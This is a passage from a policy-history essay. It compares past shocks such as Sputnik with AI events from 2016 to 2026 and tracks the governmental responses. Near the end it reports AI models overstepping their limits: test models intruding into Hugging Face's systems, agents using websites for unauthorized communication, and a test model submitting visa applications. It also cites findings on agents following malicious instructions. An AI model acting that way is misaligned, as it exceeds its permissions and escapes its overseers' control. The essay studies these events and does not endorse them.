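| SolarWinds, 2020 | A prepared plan that Congress had not already adopted | Security standards and a short-lived board |
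| Hypersonic test, 2021 | Agreement on the threat | More money for existing programs, then less |
| Iran rescue, 1980, and Beirut, 1983 | A sponsor, until 1985 | Goldwater-Nichols Act and Special Operations Command in 1986 |

Deciding which one part was missing is a judgment, and knowing the outcome makes it easier. The shocks were also chosen because little changed, which is selection bias in reverse, so the table is useful mainly for comparison with the quicker reforms. That comparison gives some support to the idea that leaders must agree on the threat. Eisenhower and his critics disagreed about how dangerous Sputnik was, but both thought that rivalry between the services was wasting time and money. There was no such shared complaint after the Tokyo attack or the hypersonic test.

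### When little change is right

Leaving an organization alone after a shock can be good judgment, and the U.S. response to China's hypersonic test is probably the best example. A glide vehicle is hard to intercept because it can change course, but it is no faster than the warhead of an ordinary long-range missile. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service point out that enemies could already hit the United States with such missiles. Air University's *Hypersonic Missiles the Path of Temptation* concludes that the United States could still retaliate after a nuclear attack despite these weapons, so it need not match China weapon for weapon.

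The test did suggest a weakness in American early-warning systems, which mainly cover the north, because a weapon that travels partway around the earth could approach over the South Pole. Better sensors would help, but the agencies that already run warning satellites and radars can buy them. Golden Dome, the large missile-defense program that Trump began in 2025, is partly a response to hypersonic weapons, although experts disagree about whether it is affordable or would work.

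The Cato Institute's *Space Force Ahead of Its Time or Dreadfully Premature* argues that the Space Force was created too early, even twelve years after the Chinese test. When the Air Force became independent in 1947, it had hundreds of thousands of people, years of combat experience and a settled doctrine, and the Space Force had nothing comparable. This is a reasonable argument against a separate service, but it does not excuse the near silence of early 2007, when the government could have reviewed the safety of its satellites without creating a new organization.

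The defense is weakest for the stolen personnel records, because an inspector had identified serious security flaws before the public knew of the theft. Stronger protection at one office would not have stopped the Russian intruders of 2020, who got in through a trusted supplier. But they spent months inside federal networks before a private company found them while investigating its own break-in.

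## AI products as shocks: ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1

Commentators have compared three AI products to Sputnik: the Go-playing program AlphaGo in 2016, the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025. The case for having produced new institutions is strongest for ChatGPT. Within a year of its release, Britain and the United States had set up bodies to test advanced AI, though neither body had a statutory basis and later governments renamed both. R1 caused sharper alarm, but most of the American policies that followed it were already under way.

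### AlphaGo and China's national plan

Go is an East Asian board game with too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. In March 2016 AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind in London, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one, at least a decade earlier than experts had expected. More than 280 million people in China watched, according to an account published by the Canadian broadcaster TVO. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world.

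On July 20, 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a national AI plan. This was 492 days after Lee's last game and 54 days after Ke's. The plan aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion.

The best evidence that AlphaGo influenced China's AI strategy comes from two professors who advised on the plan. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that they called AlphaGo's victory a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their strategy at once. *China's AI Agenda Advances* (The Diplomat, 2018) more cautiously describes the plan as "catalyzed in part" by the match and notes that the Obama administration published its own AI strategies later in 2016.

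Much of the plan was older than the match. Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, cites a count of 20 AI plans that 14 provinces issued in 2015 and 2016, including 11 from 2015, before AlphaGo played Lee. National agencies published plans for robotics and AI in April and May 2016, so soon after the match that work on them had probably begun before it. In February 2017, three months before Ke's defeat, the government added AI to its list of heavily funded "megaprojects".

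Bureaucratic interests also shaped the plan. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) point out in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* that the plan gave a new AI office to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which had been losing influence. They call the plan "not a moonshot" because it listed many aims, while the Apollo program had one. AlphaGo probably sped AI's rise on the national agenda, but local governments and ministries had already written much of the plan's content.

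### What followed ChatGPT

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Similar language models had existed for more than two years, but most people had never used one. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within about two months, so officials learned what it could do at the same time as everyone else. This simultaneous discovery fits part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, although the release caused no sudden harm.

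| Body or document | Date | Days after ChatGPT | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, funding announced | April 24, 2023 | 145 | Became the AI Safety Institute |
| Task Force Lima, the Pentagon's group on generative AI | August 10, 2023 | 253 | The Pentagon closed it in December 2024 and set up an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell |
| National Security Agency's AI Security Center, announced | September 28, 2023 | 302 | Was still publishing security advice in 2025 |
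| President Biden's executive order on AI | October 30, 2023 | 334 | President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute, announced | November 1, 2023 | 336 | Became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | November 2, 2023 | 337 | Became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 |
| US national security memorandum on AI | October 24, 2024 | 694 | A new memorandum replaced it in June 2026 |

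The case that an AI product caused institutional reorganization is strongest in Britain, where ministers cited ChatGPT by name. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, opened the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) by calling ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". She meant that people had been surprised by a technology they had made themselves, whereas a rival had built the original Sputnik.

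Britain could move quickly because the government modelled the taskforce on its COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce and had it report directly to Donelan and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. The government gave it £100 million, and no department lost anything important to it.

The British body's purpose changed during 2023. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* mostly promised economic growth, better public services and "sovereign" British capability, with safety one of several aims. By November the institute's mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test the most capable models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that people might lose control of them.

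ChatGPT alone can't explain that change. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction, and Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the AI company Anthropic. In June he chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had warned publicly about the race to build AGI, to lead the taskforce. ChatGPT had drawn attention to AI in general, and the experts then persuaded ministers that safety was the urgent problem. Bush had similarly relied on trusted scientists in 1941, but the British government could act in public because voters were already using the technology.

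Sunak had invited governments and companies to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. The American order and the two safety institutes all came within four days of one another around that meeting, so their timing depended more on the summit than on ChatGPT itself.

### How much was new in Washington

The American government already had a good deal of AI policy when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Congress had passed a law in 2020 that led the government to publish a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. The White House had issued a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022. The Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China that same month, 54 days before ChatGPT's release.

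Biden's order went further than these. It used the Defense Production Act, which had given vaccine makers priority for supplies in 2020, to make companies report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. Such a requirement would have been hard to imagine a year earlier, and ChatGPT was probably a major reason for it. ChatGPT also clearly influenced Task Force Lima, since the Pentagon created the group to work out how to use generative AI. Its link to the AI Security Center is weaker, because the center brought together security work that the National Security Agency was already doing.

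The 2024 memorandum came almost two years after ChatGPT's release, which influenced it only indirectly, through Biden's order calling for the memorandum. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave three reasons for acting: AI was advancing very fast, experts disagreed widely about what would come next, and private companies were leading its development. He also warned that the country could have the best models and still lose "because we didn't put it on the field". The memorandum ranked threats to the American AI industry as a top intelligence priority and directed national security agencies to adopt AI faster.

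### New names and little authority

None of the bodies in the table had a founding statute of its own, which made them quick to create and easy to change. Trump could revoke Biden's order on his first day back in office, whereas abolishing NASA would have required a vote in Congress. The US AI Safety Institute survived the revocation, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from its name and complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The renamed center kept testing models and working with AI companies.

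Britain had made a similar change four months earlier. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* promised that its institute's work "won't change", but said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, sees the renaming of both institutes as part of a rapid swing in international meetings from AI safety toward promoting AI.

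The British institute has lasted well despite having little formal power. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in new models and that ten other countries have set up similar organizations. But it cannot compel a company to hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished reviewing them. The institute regained access after 17 days.

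The AI Security Institute also survived the abolition of its parent department. Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the technology department in 2026, and that September ministers admitted that some of its work had not yet been reassigned, according to Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026). The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, close to the center of government. Burnham's government has set up a separate AI Taskforce in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

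### DeepSeek R1 and the price of a training run

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 worked through problems in steps before answering, and on several tests it came close to OpenAI's best public model of that kind. Anyone could download it for free. On January 27, investors sold shares in Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, because they feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. Nvidia's stock fell 17 percent, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company at the time.

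The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" the day before. Trump said it should be "a wake-up call for our industries", but added that a cheaper way of building AI could be a good thing. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) notes that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, used both phrases in a speech about the risk of losing the American lead. The three men used similar words but did not agree on what the danger was.

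Much of the alarm rested on a training cost of $5.6 million, which DeepSeek had published in December 2024 for V3, the model on which it built R1. The company reached that figure by pricing the 2.788 million hours of chip time in the final training run at $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded the cost of buying chips, which the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated at well over $500 million. In September 2025 DeepSeek said that the additional training that turned V3 into R1 had cost $294,000.

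All of these figures could be accurate, because they measure different things. It was a mistake to compare one Chinese training run with an American company's whole investment. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that one of his company's models had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that V3 roughly followed the existing trend of falling costs. He had an interest in saying so, since he ran a competitor and wanted stricter chip controls. But investors seem to have reached a similar view, because Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion by July, well above its value before the fall.

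### What Washington did after R1

Eisenhower's Defense Department founded ARPA within 126 days of Sputnik. In the same period after R1, the US government created no new AI agency. It did change several policies over the rest of the year:

| Step | Date in 2025 | Days after R1 | R1's probable influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump orders an AI action plan | January 23 | 3 | Little |
| Texas bans DeepSeek from state devices | January 31 | 11 | Decisive |
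| Government tells Nvidia it needs a license to sell its H20 chip to China | April 9 | 79 | Some |
| Commerce Department drops Biden's rule on worldwide chip exports | May 13 | 113 | Little |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation replaces the safety institute | June 3 | 134 | Some influence on its tasks |
| White House publishes the AI Action Plan | July 23 | 184 | Some influence on its contents |
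| Trump launches the Genesis Mission | November 24 | 308 | Little direct influence |

The bans on using DeepSeek's app on government devices are the only clear case of cause and effect. Other states, several federal agencies and foreign governments including Australia and Taiwan soon adopted their own bans because they worried that the app sent users' data to China. Many had already banned the Chinese-owned video app TikTok from official devices, so they had a plan to follow, and the new bans took no authority away from any agency.

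Chip policy is harder to attribute to R1, because both sides of the existing debate over export controls could cite it. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, chips whose performance Nvidia had reduced so that it could legally sell them in China. The US government banned those sales too in October 2023. Supporters of the controls argued that R1 showed how much Chinese engineers could do with whatever chips the controls let through, so the rules should be tighter. Opponents replied that the controls had failed and had pushed Chinese companies to become more efficient. DeepSeek's founder had said in 2024 that his problem was access to advanced chips, not money, which favors the supporters' view.

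The government required a license for the H20 in April, agreed in July to let Nvidia resume sales, and arranged in August to take 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to allow such sales. R1 may have contributed to the April restriction, but the later reversals owed more to Nvidia's lobbying and to trade talks with China, which controlled most of the world's supply of rare-earth magnets.

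The timing of the AI Action Plan also counts against R1 as its cause. Trump ordered the plan four days before Nvidia's shares collapsed and gave his advisers 180 days to write it. They published it one day late. He had promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal Biden's order, so he would have needed a replacement anyway. R1 may have affected the plan's content. The plan encouraged American companies to release models that anyone could download, as DeepSeek had done, and directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate Chinese models.

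The center published its evaluation of DeepSeek that September. It found that DeepSeek's models trailed the best American ones, and that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. The office had begun as part of the response to ChatGPT, but under its new name it paid more attention to foreign competition and became part of the response to DeepSeek.

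### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission looks the most like the U.S. response to Sputnik. In his order of November 24, 2025, Trump compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. He told the Department of Energy to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories, train AI models on the data and use AI agents to run experiments. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show the system working on one of them. The mission aimed to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

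In 2024, under Biden, the department had already proposed an initiative called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, which would have used the same laboratories, data and computers for much the same purpose. R1 strengthened the general argument for competing with China, but the laboratories had wanted such a program before R1 was released.

The Manhattan Project comparison also overstates what the 2025 order did. The order gave the Energy Department a new task but created no agency and provided no new money. The department had to work with companies such as OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, which owned the leading models or made the chips. Because the mission has no statute behind it, a later president can take the task away.

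### Does the Sputnik comparison mislead?

Chinese state media have objected to the comparison, which People's Daily's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) attributes to a "Cold War mentality" among Western analysts. Yet China's official news agency had celebrated R1 for coming out of nowhere and putting China ahead. American writers, including Siskind (2026) in *China's Sputnik moment*, still use the phrase.

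Liu and Widder make a more serious criticism. They argue that talk of a race justifies spending, restrictions and institutions, which people then cite as evidence that there is a race. They compared how officials and internet users in the United States and China discussed DeepSeek, and found that official accounts in Washington cited an Nvidia chip as proof that export controls leaked, while those in Beijing cited the same chip as proof that the American blockade had failed. Chinese engineers who admired R1 pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software. The two governments do compete over AI, but the argument helps explain why an unusually efficient model led American officials to call for more data centers.

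The comparison also assumes that being first matters most, which Jeffrey Ding disputes in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead economically because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers and spread new machine tools through many industries. On this view, a country gains most from a general-purpose technology by using it widely, and a rival's impressive new product is weak evidence of which country will do that.

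This is probably right about economic growth and much of military work, such as maintenance, logistics and purchasing. It is less convincing for a capability that could be decisive even if few people had it. The United States did not need to spread the atomic bomb through its economy to benefit from having it first. A lead in AI could also grow if the best models helped build their successors, though, as Sullivan said in 2024, experts disagreed widely about that possibility.

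If adoption matters most, the institutions to watch are those that put AI to use. The Pentagon created its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2021, before ChatGPT, to turn prototypes into working tools. In August 2025, about three weeks after the AI Action Plan called for American dominance, the Pentagon moved the office from the senior leadership into its research and engineering branch. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, warn that this would slow adoption by treating AI as a research project. Plumb used to run the office and may overrate its importance. But it did lose standing under her successors, in the same year that politicians of both parties compared DeepSeek to Sputnik.

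## Dangerous capabilities and AI incidents as shocks: Claude Mythos and Hugging Face

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, an AI model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, some of its models had entered the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The alarm over DeepSeek had mostly been about American companies losing their lead, but these two events concerned dangers from the leading American companies' own models. The federal government responded with an executive order, a presidential memorandum, a voluntary accord and a task force, but by early December it had not created a new agency.

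### Mythos and the order of June 2

Officials took Anthropic's warning about Mythos's hacking ability seriously, although they had reasons to discount it. Mythos had not harmed anyone, and Anthropic, which had built the model, had an interest in making it look powerful. The company was also fighting the Trump administration in court over a contract dispute with the Pentagon. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chairman of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model.

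OpenAI then released GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also had advanced hacking skills. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the release added to the concern in Washington. It also made claims about Mythos harder to dismiss as one company's marketing.

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on June 2, about two months after Anthropic's announcement. The order's timing and contents suggest that Mythos prompted it. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it is mainly about hacking. Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse in which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. He also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks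 and local utilities get better defensive tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate.

The Treasury is an unusual choice to lead work on software flaws, but Bessent had been the one warning the banks. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, worked behind the scenes for some oversight of AI. Both had direct access to the president, and the homeland security proposals of early 2001 had lacked sponsors with that access.

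The argument inside the administration probably began before Mythos. The law firm A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) describes months of reported debate between officials who worried about AI-assisted hacking and officials who wanted to avoid burdening the industry. Mythos strengthened the first group's case, but the second group still had enough influence to change the executive order.

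### Ninety days become thirty

Trump was supposed to sign an earlier version on May 21, with technology executives present. He canceled the event and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. He signed the new version twelve days later without a ceremony.

The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with an advanced model before the developer shared it with other partners, while the final order allows up to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14. The final order also added the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tested models, to the agencies required to join the discussions. The cancellation shortened the review, but participation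 was voluntary in both versions.

The order sets up the reviews in three steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and decide what score should cause concern.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a particular model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it gives the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

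The order counts the 30 days from a model's release to trusted partners, though some news reports described them as a review before the later public release. The difference could matter a great deal for a model like Mythos, which Anthropic's partners had been using for more than a month while the public still had no access. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic said it had added another 150 organizations to its partners.

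The order also states that its section on AI models does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. It does not restore the compulsory reporting in President Biden's 2023 order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the new policy but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The criticism is fair, though the new order restored only part of what Trump had revoked.

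Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute had a different objection. He approved of the voluntary approach but thought the order gave the NSA's director too much discretion over which models to examine. The government could use that discretion against a company it was already fighting, such as Anthropic. The order has few explicit safeguards against this, since officials set the threshold in secret.

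### A memorandum about something else

On June 5, three days after the order, Trump signed a second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum of October 2024. The two documents do not appear to be a single response to Mythos, since NSPM-11 does not mention Mythos and its main purpose is to get the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI faster.

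The memorandum's strongest language concerns the companies that sell AI to the government. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". He ordered national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company could disable or alter a system that American forces depended on. As far as the law allowed, agencies also had to end contracts with companies that repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, though they could grant exceptions of up to a year. These terms fit the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic better than the danger of AI-assisted hacking. Anthropic may therefore have influenced both documents, this one through its dispute as a supplier and the other through its model Mythos.

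A few parts of NSPM-11 bear on dangerous models. The NSA's AI Security Center must help willing companies protect their most advanced systems from theft. Other officials must write common AI testing methods and security practices. The memorandum also calls for a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government could bring in when needed, but it requires officials only to "initiate efforts" to establish it.

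Critics of the memorandum worried more about civil liberties than about hacking. EPIC, a privacy group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum sped up the use of AI while giving "lip service" to constitutional rights.

### Did the agencies meet their deadlines?

The order's deadlines fell on July 2 and August 1, and the memorandum's on September 3 and October 3. The best evidence of progress concerns the voluntary reviews. By early October, according to Curi's sources, reviews managed within the Commerce Department had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In September, the White House reportedly asked that American reviews come before Britain's, which suggests that the process was working by then. The agencies therefore cannot have finished designing it long after August 1, though they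 may have missed that deadline.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether most of the other deadlines were met. The test of hacking ability is classified, and so is an annex to NSPM-11 that was due in September. Agencies have to send their testing methods and security strategy to White House officials before publishing anything. Some tasks are so loosely worded that almost any effort would satisfy them. The Pentagon, for instance, had 30 days to make cyber defense a priority by "taking appropriate and expeditious action".

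The order told the Office of Personnel Management to expand recruitment through the US Tech Force, a program launched in December 2025 that had hired only ten people by late May. It provided no new money and asked the White House budget office to see whether existing grant programs had money to spare.

### From Hugging Face to a voluntary accord

OpenAI's disclosure in July exposed a gap in the June order, which dealt mainly with how outsiders might use a powerful model. The Hugging Face intrusion happened while a company was testing its own models, and a government review shortly before release would not necessarily prevent an accident earlier in development.

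The intrusion had an identifiable victim, so it was closer to Birkland's idea of a focusing event than the announcement of Mythos had been. But no foreign government was responsible, and the company whose models caused the incident had reported it. Members of Congress who wanted an enemy to organize against had no obvious one, as had been the case after Aum Shinrikyo's leader was arrested in 1995.

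More incidents followed. *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) cites a September 9 Reuters report in which researchers said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more websites for unauthorized communication. In October the government took up a case in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications.

On September 29, 70 days after the Hugging Face disclosure, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord, which he called "morally binding". Under it, the companies would largely police themselves. The run of incidents probably contributed more to the accord than any single one did, so the 70 days since the first disclosure are not simply the time it took to react to it.

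Officials had an argument for relying on the companies. Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, told Curi that fixed rules could quickly become outdated and have unintended effects. He and other officials also believe that outside audits, reported directly to a company's board, would have serious consequences under securities law. Presumably directors who learned of a danger and hid it from investors would risk lawsuits or penalties. That could be a real incentive, but securities law protects investors and does much less for the public or for another company whose systems an AI model has entered.

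Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to decide how far their own oversight goes. Steele (2026) made a related argument in *Financial Crises Teach Us* six days before the accord. Drawing on the history of financial regulation, Steele accepts a narrow role for industry bodies that regulate their own members but argues that they cannot replace public oversight.

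### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 75 days after the disclosure. The name comes from his attempt to rename AI "super intelligence". According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it reports to Trump and Wiles and will consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers it would have.

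Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. The other leaders are Kupor, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. All of them have other jobs, and Clayton now has to coordinate a second group over which he has little direct authority.

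The leaders disagree about how much the government should oversee AI. Michael and David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, are wary of rules that might slow development or reduce competition, whereas Bessent and Wiles have favored some oversight. Kupor said there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the need to win, but agreement on that goal does not settle whether a dangerous model calls for a new regulator.

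The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. This started a 120-day clock that runs out on February 12, 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the members asked the president's council of science advisers to study three kinds of risk:

- attacks on computer systems and critical infrastructure
- biological dangers and technology with both civilian and military uses
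- "model control and accountability"

The last subject covers incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which the June order had not clearly addressed.

Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders told companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. But the White House said the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, and without them it is unclear what the government would do to a company that reported late. Michael is also one of the officials most skeptical of regulation, which might make companies trust the system more but could also leave it weak.

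The main American responses look like this when sorted by type:

| Response | Date in 2026 | Type | Money, staff and legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order on AI security | June 2 | Order | No new money, more recruitment through an existing program, no new statute |
| NSPM-11 | June 5 | Order | Some projects depend on money from Congress, a reserve of experts is planned, no new statute |
| White House accord | September 29 | Voluntary pledge | No legal force |
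| Super Intelligence Force | October 4 | Commission | Led by officials with other jobs, no statute |
| Study of AI risks | Requested October 15 | Commission | Done by an existing council |

None of these is a new agency. The Super Intelligence Force mainly advises the president, who can shelve its recommendations, so despite its military-sounding name it resembles the Gaither committee of 1957 more than the Space Force.

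### Proposals in Congress and a committee in Britain

Some members of Congress wanted much more. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) calls it a plan for comprehensive government control of AI and advanced computing, and one of the most radical bills in American history. The institute favors free markets and opposes the bill, so its description isn't neutral, but a ban would require the kind of legal authority that the administration has avoided creating.

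Another proposal would require AI companies to be able to shut down their services on government orders. The Center for Data Innovation doubts that this would solve the problem of AI agents acting in harmful and unpredictable ways. A government could order a shutdown only after somebody had noticed and reported the problem, so the law would depend on good incident reporting.

In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30 that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He had warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, a broader concern than those raised by the summer's incidents. A committee led by the prime minister can settle disputes between departments quickly, but it does not by itself give anyone power over an AI company. Burnham also wanted international principles to come before a British AI law.

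### The cryptography request

The most forceful American intervention may have happened in secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government and the leading AI companies had been discussing encryption privately since the summer. Encryption relies on very hard mathematical problems to protect messages, bank transfers and much else. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on these problems. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

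According to this account, the administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because China might steal the results. Faisal's summary of a December 3 *New York Times* report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), adds that the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to limit any later research to a small team that would work closely with the agency.

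On December 5 the two companies confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the work but did not announce a pause. Three days later the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The weaknesses and the private discussions are therefore better established than the exact request, for which the public evidence comes mainly from unnamed sources.

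This shock, like the American decision to pursue an atomic bomb in 1941, began with secret knowledge from technical experts, but the NSA had to ask private companies to cooperate. In early December it also publicly warned organizations to upgrade their encryption and published guidelines for doing so, sooner than the companies had expected.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but considers the cooperation over encryption smart and proactive. The NSA is a sensible place for such work because it has more codebreaking experts than any other federal agency. The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the reviews work or whether the agency treats companies equally. If a company can formally refuse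 but fears losing the government's goodwill, a voluntary review may work much like a compulsory one.

### A first stage or a substitute?

It is reasonable to see all this as the beginning of a reorganization. Kupor has suggested the task force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies, though he said it was too early to know. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA, supports the task force in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026). He thinks self-regulation can be effective but that safety and public trust also require the government and other groups to take part.

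This view has some historical support. After September 11, too, the government created a weak White House office more than a year before it created the Department of Homeland Security. By December 8, 2026, 140 days had passed since the Hugging Face disclosure, less than half the time it took to create NASA after Sputnik. It is too early to conclude that the incidents of 2026 will lead to no new institution.

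The opposing view is that the accord and the task force are substitutes for a reorganization. Officials have said they prefer self-policing to legislation, which fits this view. A pledge lets a president respond to public concern without asking Congress for anything, and a commission can postpone hard decisions until attention has moved elsewhere. Wheeler's and Steele's objections are strongest on this point, because the companies that caused the incidents kept most of the responsibility for preventing the next ones.

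So far the second view describes the public response better. The main evidence against it is the NSA's new role. Under the June order, the agency's director decides which models count as dangerous, which no official did before, and the agency seems to have used its influence more widely than the order required. This is a partial reorganization inside an existing agency. It needed no new statute and faced less resistance than a new regulator would have, but another president could remove that responsibility with a new order.

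## What kind of AI event could trigger a reorganization

The AI incidents of 2026 had not led to a new American agency by early December, but another kind of event might. The table rates six possible events on each of the seven parts of a rapid reorganization. "Strong" means that the event would probably supply that part in the United States as it was in late 2026, "partial" that it might, and "weak" that it probably would not.

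| Event | Signal | Agreement | Plan | Sponsor | Authority and money | Way past the losers | Reason to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival state takes a visible lead | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| An AI-assisted attack causes mass harm | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| An AI system acts outside human control and kills people | Strong | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial |
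| Experts secretly find that AI has broken something vital | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Many people suddenly lose their jobs | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| AI progresses steadily, with no single event | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak | Weak | Weak | Partial |

A rival's lead would be obvious if it came as a product anyone could try, as DeepSeek R1 did. People could still disagree about the danger, as they did over R1. A commission has already proposed a national program, and the Trump administration agrees on the need to win, so a plan and a political sponsor would already be in place. Existing law would let the government claim some supplies and contracts, but a large program would need money from Congress. AI companies might resist losing control of their models, though contracts could win many of them over. The rivalry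 would continue after the initial alarm faded, as the space race did.

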